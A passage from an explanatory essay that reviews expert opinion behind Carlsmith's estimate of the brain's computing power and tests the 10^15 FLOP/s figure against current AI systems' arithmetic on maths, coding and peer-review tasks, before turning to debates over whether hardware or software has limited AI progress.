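Jonas and Kording wrote the 2017 microprocessor study together, so they may share some of their reasons for caution, and we shouldn't count their views as independent.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Many of these disagreements seem to come from different starting points. Some specialists start with simple models that have had some success and ask for strong evidence that anything more is necessary. Carlsmith's example is Markus Meister, who granted that the brain could in theory rely on complex chemical computations carried out by proteins, but did not take this as his default. Others start with the complexity that biologists can see in cells and ask for strong evidence that a simplified model keeps everything that matters. Larson suggested focusing on the most conservative estimate, the one that requires the most computing power, until more is known.

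The existing evidence is too weak to meet either demand, so a person's starting point can largely determine the answer. Larson's rule makes sense for someone buying a computer who must not end up with too little capacity. It is less suitable for a best guess, because it deliberately picks a number that is probably too high. Starting with the simplest model risks an estimate that is too low if nobody looks hard for what the model leaves out.

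Specialists used evolution to argue for both defaults, and it doesn't settle which is better. Marblestone suggested that the earliest synapses did something primitive, such as moving part of the body when dopamine arrived. If evolution then mostly recombined simple parts, as the physicist Jared Kaplan also expected, human neurons should still be fairly simple. De Schutter argued that evolution adds complexity, while an engineer tries to keep a design simple, and that the complexity biologists find is there for good reasons.

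Many of the people Carlsmith talked to said that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition in which a scientist trained, or the wish for one's own research to be important or tractable. That wish could bias people toward or against thinking that the details matter, depending on whether they work with detailed models or simple ones.

The popularity of simple models among neuroscientists is also only indirect evidence, because researchers normally choose models that are easy to run, fit to data and understand. A researcher might use simple models today while believing that a complete account will need complex ones. Another might build detailed models to find out which details can be left out.

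### Polls and surveys of specialists

Structured elicitation is a more formal way to collect expert judgement. The organisers ask every expert the same precisely worded questions and request a range as well as a best guess. They can also test the experts on questions whose answers are known, to see whether their 90% ranges contain the right answer about 90% of the time. The ratio of glia to neurons would have made a good test question, since anyone who relied on the old claim of ten to one and gave a narrow range around it would have been wrong.

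The organisers then combine the answers, and their method can matter as much as their choice of experts. Suppose one expert thinks the brain's tasks need 10^14 FLOP/s and another thinks they need 10^20. The ordinary average is 5 × 10^19, while averaging the exponents gives 10^17. Both are estimates of the FLOP/s needed. To get a probability that 10^15 is enough, the organisers could average the experts' probabilities, so 90% from the first and 10% from the second would give 50%. Carlsmith's interviews can't support calculations like these, but they let people explain their reasons and raise ideas that a questionnaire might have missed, such as Kording's about ion channels.

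In an informal poll, participants in the 2007 brain emulation workshop favoured levels of detail that require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, so even the consensus covered a factor of ten million.

The participants included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both published much lower estimates of the brain's computing power. Merkle estimated 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second in 1989, and Freitas estimated about 10^12 in 1996. They may not have changed their minds, because the poll was about how closely a copy has to follow the brain's biology, not how much the brain computes. Carlsmith also thinks strong selection effects probably influenced who attended.

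Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a much larger survey in *PLOS One* in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, they asked 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory experts, about preserving a brain and later recovering its memories. On average, the participants gave a 40% probability that people could one day emulate a human brain. One of the survey's organisers explains in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that researchers such as Ken Hayworth had already published their own analyses, but it was unclear how far the public should trust any one person's opinion. Hayworth had attended the 2007 workshop.

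In the survey, 70.5% of participants agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. This supports Carlsmith's assumption that synapses are the main thing that changes when the brain learns. But the participants did not agree on which physical features, or what scale of detail, are critical for storing a memory, so Kording and Jonas are not clearly outliers in doubting that counting only synapses is enough.

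We can't infer from the survey how many FLOP/s learning requires, because two people can agree that a memory is stored in a synapse's strength and still disagree about how much computation the brain does to decide when to change that strength. The 40% for emulation isn't a probability about computing power either, because an attempt could fail if preservation or scanning loses information, even on a computer with unlimited speed.

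### From interviews to credences

Carlsmith formed his probabilities by judgement, and writes that his conclusions come from his "own subjective synthesis" of the evidence. The specialists' opinions influenced how much weight he gave each method, but he didn't simply count how many people supported each view.

Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method, partly because of the arguments for it and partly because various specialists were sympathetic to its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

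In his conclusion he assesses several sizes of budget:

| FLOP/s | What the budget would cover | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | Models that don't represent every neuron and synapse | Plausibly enough, even for a fairly brain-like model |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | About 1 FLOP per spike through synapse, with simple neuron models | Plausible, and the default in the literature |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | About 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, with neuron models up to Hodgkin-Huxley | Also plausible, especially to cover learning |
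| Above 10^17 | Detailed biophysical models, a large network for each neuron, or learning rules that need far more computation | Possible, but without much strong positive evidence |

He did not always defer to the people he interviewed, and his firing rates are mostly lower than theirs. If he had used Zador's 1 Hz and Kording's 10 Hz as his low and high rates and kept his other assumptions, his estimate for synaptic transmission would have been 10^14 to 10^18 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 10^16 instead of 10^15.

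He relied on specialists more when he set the top of his range for firing decisions at 10^17. That choice depends partly on his impression that a substantial fraction, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists who have a view would consider a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron more detailed than necessary. He added nothing significant for glia, neuromodulators and other signals, mainly because of a similar impression of the field. A biased sample of interviewees would distort his estimate most through these two judgments, and few public comments are available to check them against.

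Carlsmith also considers the objection that his range is likely to be too low because there are so many ways it could be. Dendrites, learning, glia and faster time steps could each require more computation than he allows. The chance that at least one of them does depends on whether these possibilities are independent. If there were ten, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) if they were independent, but only 10% if they were all right or wrong together. They probably aren't independent. A brain that does sophisticated computation at its synapses is more likely to do it in its dendrites too, and Carlsmith's impression is that specialists who favour simplicity or complexity on one question tend to favour it on the others. There are also several ways the range could be too high, and he finds the case for those stronger overall.

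In an appendix he gives more specific probabilities for one type of brain model, chosen because it best fits the mechanistic evidence he had thought about most. His median estimate of the computing power needed to run it is around 10^15 FLOP/s, meaning he thinks it about as likely to need more as less. He doesn't give probabilities this specific for the minimum needed by any method, because that would require answering further questions.

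The median for this one type of model helps explain why he considers 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough. If there is about a 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s can run the brain-like model, the chance that it can match the brain by some method must be at least that high. Suppose, for illustration, that if the brain-like model needs more, there is still a 20% chance that a quite different program could do the same tasks within 10^15. The overall probability is then 50% plus 20% of the other 50%, or 60%.

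Carlsmith's second probability, that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s, draws heavily on the physicists and on Christiano, who argued from how much energy the brain uses. Carlsmith thinks even 10^20 or 10^21 is likely more than necessary. But his headline probabilities support 90% confidence only at 10^21 FLOP/s or above, which is a million times the 10^15 he considers more likely than not to be enough.

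### How others have read the result

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, which puts more than half of his probability for the minimum at or below that figure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) presents his two headline figures, 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s, as the ends of a range. His own range, from the mechanistic method, is 10^13 to 10^17. The middle of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^18, a thousand times the median Carlsmith gives in the appendix.

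Other writers have reached 10^15 without using Carlsmith's report, but their estimates aren't always independent support for the figure. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and one firing per second, and suggested that about 10^15 FLOP/s might be enough to simulate a human brain, though he noted many poorly understood complications. Both his calculation and Carlsmith's count spikes at synapses, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

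Coefficient Giving now publishes Carlsmith's report with a warning that some of its content may be outdated. His probabilities date from September 2020, so they don't reflect later work on neuron models, such as the much smaller ELM neuron or the comparison of human and rat cells.

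## What AI systems now running show about 10^15 FLOP/s

AI systems now do many tasks that only people could do in 2020, when Carlsmith gave his probabilities, so we can test the 10^15 FLOP/s figure more directly. If a system does a task as well as a person while performing fewer than 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for that task. The test doesn't depend on how much of the brain the task uses, which was the hardest quantity to estimate in the functional method.

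A system's failure at a task is much weaker evidence than a success, because better software might succeed with the same FLOP/s. Carlsmith's claim covers every task a human brain can do, so success at one task confirms it only for that task.

### How much arithmetic a language model does

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the computer multiplies each of the model's parameters by some input and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a good rule of thumb is:

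FLOPs per token = 2 × number of active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only some parameters are active for each token. The parameters are divided into many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

The rule is easiest to apply to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral, an AI company in Paris, released the weights of its Mistral Large 4 model on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). When the company previewed the model three weeks earlier, Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave the number of active parameters as 49 billion. The model's documentation from Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion, out of 1.05 trillion in total. The difference hardly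 affects the result:

- 49 billion active parameters: 2 × 49 × 10^9 = 9.8 × 10^10 FLOPs per token;
- 52 billion active parameters: 2 × 52 × 10^9 = 1.04 × 10^11 FLOPs per token.

Both figures round to 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can type, the model performs about 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1% of 10^15. Even if every token used all 1.05 trillion parameters, the model would perform only 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

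At this speed the model uses a parameter about 5 × 10^12 times per second. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses per second, so the model does less than the brain even if each use of a parameter counts as one spike through a synapse.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares each new token with the earlier ones. In the standard design, attention takes about 4 FLOPs per layer for each earlier token and each number in the vector that represents a token. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers would therefore use 4 × 60 × 8,000, or about 1.9 × 10^6, FLOPs on attention for each earlier token. The layer count and vector size are round figures for illustration, not Mistral's design.

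With 10,000 earlier tokens, attention adds about a fifth to the 10^11 FLOPs from the rule. With a million, the most text Mistral Large 4 can handle at once, attention would take about 1.9 × 10^12 FLOPs per token, or 19 times as much as everything else. At 100 tokens per second, the total would be 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, still under 10^15. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less computation, so their FLOPs per token grow more slowly as the text gets longer.

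The model also has to process the text it receives, and the rule applies to those tokens too. When a user asks about a long document, processing the document can take far more computation than generating the answer.

The count of active parameters also omits the computation done by tools when a model searches the web, runs a program or sends a proof to software that checks it. Whether to include this computation depends on the task. Human programmers also run code on computers, so it seems fair to leave out the computer's work on both sides. Putnam contestants have only pencil and paper, so the tools' computation should be included for that task.

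### What one chip can do

Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, 25 times the speed of a V100 and two and a half times Carlsmith's figure for the whole brain. Generating a single stream of text with the model at 100 tokens per second takes 0.4% of one chip's rated speed.

A chip generating a single stream of text runs far below its peak rate because it has to fetch the active parameters from memory for every token. At one byte per parameter, that is 52 gigabytes. The chip can move about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, so each token takes at least 6.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 150 tokens per second. At that speed, its arithmetic units perform about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than 1% of their peak.

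Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter for several tokens after fetching it. The chip has to perform about 310 FLOPs for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each token takes only 2 FLOPs per parameter, so the chip has to use each parameter it fetches for about 155 tokens. In a mixture of experts, different tokens use different parameters. Mistral Large 4 uses about one in 20 of its parameters for each token, so a chip would need roughly 3,000 conversations at once to reach its peak. Processing a long input is more efficient, since the chip has all the tokens from the start and can process many together.

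Carlsmith's estimates assume a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to use all its FLOP/s, so his figure of 10^15 should be compared with the arithmetic the model needs for one conversation, about 10^13 FLOP/s. The hardware's capacity is much higher because the model needs many chips to hold it in memory. At one byte per parameter, the full model takes up about a terabyte, and each chip has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory. Running it therefore takes at least six chips, with a combined peak of 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 15 times Carlsmith's figure.

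### Rate and total

Carlsmith's sample tasks have time limits, so a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s can use only a fixed number of FLOPs on each. In an hour it can perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, enough for Mistral Large 4 to process about 36 million tokens. Six hours is enough for about 216 million tokens, and a week for about 6 billion.

By comparison, the model needs about 10^16 FLOPs to produce 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that many in ten seconds. The 100,000 tokens include any reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. At 100 tokens per second, the model would take 17 minutes to produce them.

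One copy of the model can't use the whole hourly budget, because it has to finish each token before starting the next. The budget is enough for 100 copies running side by side, each at 100 tokens per second. The copies could try different approaches to the same problem or divide the work. A system running 1,000 copies at that speed needs 10^16 FLOP/s, so its success wouldn't show that 10^15 is enough.

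Long runs can also use up the budget. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running it and trying to fix any errors. Mistral published a chart of coding agents' average token use per task, with a scale that goes up to 20 million tokens. The table below shows how total computation grows with the number of tokens for a model that needs 10^11 FLOPs per token.

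| Work done | Tokens | FLOPs | Share of one hour at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 100,000 | 10^16 | 0.3% |
| One agent run | 5 million | 5 × 10^17 | 14% |
| One very long agent run | 20 million | 2 × 10^18 | 56% |
| 1,000 long answers to the same problem | 100 million | 10^19 | 280% |
| Ten very long agent runs | 200 million | 2 × 10^19 | 560% |

The agent figures could be too high because an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a token total may count the same text many times. The computer can store its intermediate results for that text and avoid most of the repeated work, which is why Mistral charges only a tenth of the normal input price for it. The figures could also be too low because the table leaves out attention. If the agent had an average of 100,000 earlier tokens to attend to, the illustrative model above would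 need about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. A run of 20 million new tokens would then take 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, more than 10^15 FLOP/s provides in an hour.

If a system makes 1,000 attempts and one is correct, the computation behind that success includes all 1,000 attempts, plus the work of identifying the correct one. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs or programs that come with good tests.

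### Putnam problems

Carlsmith's mathematics task is a perfect Putnam score within six hours. The closest test of it took place on 6 December 2025, when the start-up Axiom Math gave that year's problems to its system, AxiomProver. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company each half of the exam as that half began, so the problems could not have been in the system's training data. AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

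AxiomProver eventually solved all twelve problems, but only eight within the six-hour limit. If each of those eight solutions earned full marks, it would have scored 80 out of 120.

AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes errors in the reasoning very unlikely, though someone still has to confirm that the formal version of a problem matches the original. Putnam judges don't normally mark answers in this form.

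Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the time and number of tokens for individual problems. These don't convert directly into FLOPs, because the conversion depends on the size of the models involved. If every token took 10^11 FLOPs, as with Mistral Large 4, the first three problems would work out as follows:

| Problem | Time | Tokens | FLOPs | Average FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 minutes | 7 million | 7 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
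| A2 | 185 minutes | 6 million | 6 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 |
| A3 | 165 minutes | 8 million | 8 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^13 |

Each rate is well under 10^15, but a contestant has to solve all 12 problems in the six hours. If the average problem took 7 million tokens, the whole exam would take 8.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, about 40% of the budget. A model with three times as many active parameters would exceed the budget. The four late problems probably took more tokens than average. AxiomProver also spent 185 minutes on A2 alone, which is more than the three hours contestants get for the first six problems together.

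Aleph, a system from another company, Logical Intelligence, also writes proofs in Lean. The company's *Aleph prover* reports that Aleph had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from past competitions, by 25 August 2026. Because the problems are old and many have public solutions, this is weaker evidence than a live exam. Aleph also took an average of 6 hours and 9 minutes per problem, slightly more than a contestant gets for all 12 problems in the competition.

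Solved problems cost $73.98 on average and $1,468.74 at most. Prices are a poor guide to computation, but they allow a rough check. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so $73.98 would buy about 35 million tokens from Mistral Large 4, or 3.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. Spread over Aleph's average time, that is 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. By the same conversion, the most expensive problem would have taken 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, more than three times what a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do in six hours.

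A system doesn't need to specialise in mathematics to do this. Google's LEAP has a general-purpose language model check each step with Lean and revise the steps that fail. It solved all 12 of the 2025 problems, according to traeai's *Putnam 2025*, an entry on a site that collects AI news. On a separate set of olympiad problems, LEAP solved 70%, while single attempts solved fewer than 10%. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking and revising, which takes extra computation. An estimate based on a single attempt would be far below the computation LEAP needs.

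NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score for their AI models on the July 2026 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded the answers and that no one was allowed to help its model.

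The IMO is a different exam, but these results fill two of the gaps in Axiom's result, because the systems met a time limit and human organisers graded their work. They make it likely that an AI system can now get a perfect score on a new Putnam exam in six hours. It is less certain that a system can do this on less than 10^15 FLOP/s, because the calculations above all use the size or price of Mistral's model. Systems that make very many attempts might need more.

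### Software problems

Carlsmith doesn't specify how complex the software problem in his one-hour programming task is. He mentions a simpler task from a 2018 survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, which was to write short, readable Python code for basic algorithms such as sorting a list. Developers now test coding agents on much harder tasks.

Mistral reports several scores for Mistral Large 4:

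- 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal;
- 48% on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding tests;
- 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code, prove that they are real and fix them without breaking anything else;
- 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the AI company Cognition, which asks whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the agent's changes.

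Mistral chose which scores to publish, in an announcement that is partly an advertisement, but the scores are low enough to show that the model still fails many of these tasks. The gap between FrontierCode and the others suggests that writing code that works is easier than writing code that an experienced programmer would want to keep. Carlsmith's wording requires only that the code solve the problem, so FrontierCode sets a higher standard than his task does.

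The tasks the model completes seem to require modest computation. An agent that used 5 million tokens in an hour would average 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and one that used 20 million would average 5.6 × 10^14, both under 10^15 before counting the computation for attention. A percentage score doesn't show how long each task took or how long a person would have needed, so we can't use it to determine exactly how many of the successes meet Carlsmith's one-hour limit.

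The failures don't show that the tasks need more FLOP/s. The preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, and three weeks of further training raised this to 41% and cut output tokens by 30%. The model was about the same size, so it did more tasks with less computation. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, scores about the same as Mistral Large 4 on the Coding Agent Index, but Mistral's model uses 47% fewer tokens per task. The amount of computation a task takes evidently depends a lot on how well developers have trained the model.

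Closed models, whose weights developers don't release, can do better than open-weight ones. In 78% of Surge Code's blind comparisons, people preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to code from Mistral Large 4. Scores for open-weight models therefore understate what the best AI systems can do.

Developers usually don't disclose the size of closed models, so we can't calculate their FLOP/s. But we can calculate how large a model would have to be to reach 10^15 FLOP/s. For a single stream at 100 tokens per second, each token would have to take 10^13 FLOPs, which means 5 trillion active parameters. That is almost 100 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has. A closed model could be several times larger than Mistral's and still stay well below 10^15 FLOP/s, as long as it didn't run many copies in parallel.

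### Peer review

The third task, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average reviewer would, needs far less computation than 10^15 FLOP/s provides in that time. Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens, enough for a long paper and its supplementary material, and then writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and comments. At 10^11 FLOPs per token, this takes 7 × 10^15 FLOPs, or seven seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. The computation available in a week is more than 80,000 times as large. A model could reread the paper thousands of times, look up every reference and check the statistics while using only a small part of it.

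It is much harder to say whether the review is good enough, because there is no agreed way to mark one, as there is for a Putnam solution or a program with tests. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Carlsmith chose this task before he had seen results from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He added in a note that it was perhaps debatable whether GPT-3 could already do it, depending on one's opinion of peer review. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so it needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, more than three times as many as Mistral Large 4.

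The note is partly a joke about reviewers, but there is a real problem with the task. An average reviewer may miss serious errors, so matching one is a lower standard than reviewing well. A model can also write something that reads like a competent review without having understood the paper, so fluent reviews alone aren't enough to count this task as a success. A convincing test would give editors a mix of human and AI reviews of newly submitted papers, without saying which were which, and later check which reviews had found real flaws.

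### Long tasks, learning and movement

All three sample tasks take between an hour and a week, but people also do work that lasts months. Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they notice and correct many of them. An AI system that can do the same will be much more reliable than these percentages imply, though checking takes extra tokens.

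Learning is a separate problem. A person gets better at a new job over the first few weeks, and Carlsmith's figure has to include the computing power for this learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people are using it, though it can use information from earlier in a conversation or from notes it has saved. Mistral Large 4 improved a lot in the three weeks before its release, but only because Mistral trained it further.

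Continual learning would probably take less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating the parameters by gradient descent takes roughly two or three times as many FLOPs per token as running the model. For Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens per second, that is at most about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But a model that updated itself this way might need far more examples than a person does, or forget what it already knew. If it had to go over each experience thousands of times to learn what a person learns from having it once, the total could exceed 10^15 FLOP/s.

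Using a computer through its screen, as office workers do, depends on vision. Suppose a model like Mistral Large 4 turns each picture of the screen into 2,000 tokens. Processing one picture then takes 2 × 10^14 FLOPs. At one picture a second, which is fast enough for filling in a form, the model would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At ten pictures a second, the speed Carlsmith uses for human vision, it would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the 10^15 FLOP/s limit.

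Physical skills such as catching a ball make this harder, because the system must process what it sees and respond within a fraction of a second, so it can't spread the computation over a longer time. But a language model with 52 billion active parameters is an inefficient way to do this. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier in Carlsmith's visual cortex estimate, needs only 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, although it does much less with them. A robot could use small, fast networks for seeing and moving and consult a large model only occasionally. Scores in mathematics and programming are very little help in judging whether such a robot can match a person's skill.

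No number of successes can prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for every task, since a single task that needs 10^17 would make the claim false. But the same general-purpose models solve mathematical problems, write code and comment on papers, so success at one of these tasks makes success at similar tasks more likely. The evidence is strongest for work that consists of reading, reasoning and writing, and much weaker for physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

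## Whether software or hardware has been the limit

Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for every task a human brain can do, given the right software, people may not be able to write or train that software. Computers in 2020 already reached the FLOP/s figures Carlsmith found most plausible, but he didn't conclude that AI systems as capable as the brain would arrive soon.

"Software matters more than hardware" can mean that a fast computer is useless without the right program, which hardly anyone disputes. It can also mean that the date of human-level AI depends on when somebody finds that program, however cheap computers become, or that extra money and people should go into software. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the other two.

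### Dating human-level AI by hardware

Hans Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain several times from the 1970s to the 1990s. Moravec later recalled how his dates had moved:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
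| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but much of the delay in his forecast had to do with money. In 1974 he imagined a project that would connect a million single-chip computers for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected AI researchers to get even a supercomputer, so he predicted when ordinary laboratories would be able to afford powerful enough machines.

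His adviser, John McCarthy, held the opposite view. McCarthy wrote that existing computers, which ran at about 10^6 operations per second, were fast enough for human-level AI, and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Estimates based on the brain can't refute him, because they don't give the minimum computing power that human-level AI needs. But decades of theory haven't produced a human-level program that runs on such a computer, and for one conversation a current language model uses about ten million times as much computing power as those computers had.

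*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues, mainly from the history of AI, that AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for decades, then reached 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, and robots began to do things like driving long distances.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought processor speed limited progress there. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those.

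Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both far more computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. That knowledge is software, so he was conceding part of Hanson's point. He expected engineers to acquire it by trial and error, much as evolution had, and a commercial robotics industry to pay for the work. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10^14 operations per second, but he still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

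Ray Kurzweil also relied on hardware trends. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil expected in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He spent a chapter of his 2005 book on software, and argued that scientists would develop it by reverse-engineering the brain.

The hardware forecasts had mixed success. According to Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec predicted supercomputers with 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and several existed by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too optimistic. In 2020 a V100 chip gave about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, which was 2,000 times less than he had predicted. Moravec's forecast of 10^14 for $1,000 by 2030 was only ten times more than the V100 gave.

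### What a petascale computer could have done in 2008

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first computer to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. Human-level AI did not follow, though it should have if Carlsmith's figure is right and hardware was the only limit.

Mistral Large 4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to produce 100 tokens per second. If we set aside memory and bandwidth, Roadrunner had enough computing power in 2008 to run a hundred conversations with this model at once, so software was the only thing missing for the tasks the model can do.

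But nobody could have produced those weights in 2008, even with full instructions. Mistral trained the model on 4,000 chips with a combined peak of about 10^19 FLOP/s. Roadrunner would have needed about 27 years to do what those chips can do in one day. Even GPT-3, which required about 10^23 FLOPs to train, would have taken Roadrunner more than three years at full speed.

The main argument that hardware sets the pace of software is that a computer can easily be fast enough to run a program but far too slow to have produced it through training. Carlsmith describes training in machine learning as turning computation, data and other resources into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself, and the computer had to run the program throughout those games.

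Training the image classifier ResNet-152, for example, took 10^19 FLOPs, a billion times as many as classifying one picture. At one million operations per second, the speed of AI laboratories' computers in the 1980s, classifying one picture would take nearly three hours and training about 300,000 years.

However, the same network shows that hardware can be ready long before the software. Virginia Tech's machine, which ran at 10^13 FLOP/s, could in theory have trained ResNet-152 in 12 days in 2004, but researchers did not publish the network until 2015. In 2004 they lacked the large set of labelled pictures they later used, and they didn't know how to train a network with 152 layers.

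Discovering a new method also takes more computing power than the final training run, because research involves many failed attempts. A thousand runs of that size would have taken the 2004 machine more than 30 years. Roadrunner could have done them in about four months, and by the 2010s much cheaper machines had made such experiments routine.

### Simulated worms, flies and mice

Brain simulations are a better example of software holding back a field that has enough hardware. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues connected a detailed model of 136 of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated body that crawled towards food, but nobody has yet published a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. As with the OpenWorm project, researchers have enough computing power but don't know enough about the neurons.

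In the same year, Shiu and colleagues used a laptop to simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Using very simple model neurons and a new wiring diagram, they correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. The fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, so the size of a brain evidently isn't what makes it hard to simulate. But predicting which cells take part in a few reflexes is much easier than reproducing a fly's behaviour.

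Hardware matters more for detailed simulations. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about 9 million neurons of a mouse's cortex, with 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was divided into many compartments, and simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 300,000 machines like Fugaku.

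Simulations with simpler neurons had reached human scale by 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors, taking 50 days for one second of activity. The model produced brain-like rhythms, but running it a million times faster would only have produced the same rhythms sooner. Nobody knew the brain's actual connections, so Izhikevich had to generate them at random within anatomical rules.

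This is strong evidence that people don't know how to copy a brain, but much weaker evidence about AI in general, because a trained network can learn a task without anyone measuring a brain.

### How quickly software improves

Researchers can measure progress in software, which they usually call algorithmic progress, by how much less computation it takes each year to train a system with a given ability. In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

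The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on the ability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithmic progress look small, because early models can reach it with moderately more compute. If the target is hard, an early design may need enormously more compute, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better algorithms.

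For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, which put the reduction at about 3 to 4 times a year. One comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a higher figure with a method that covers models too far apart to take the same tests. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this equation:

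score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then relate capability to F, the training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

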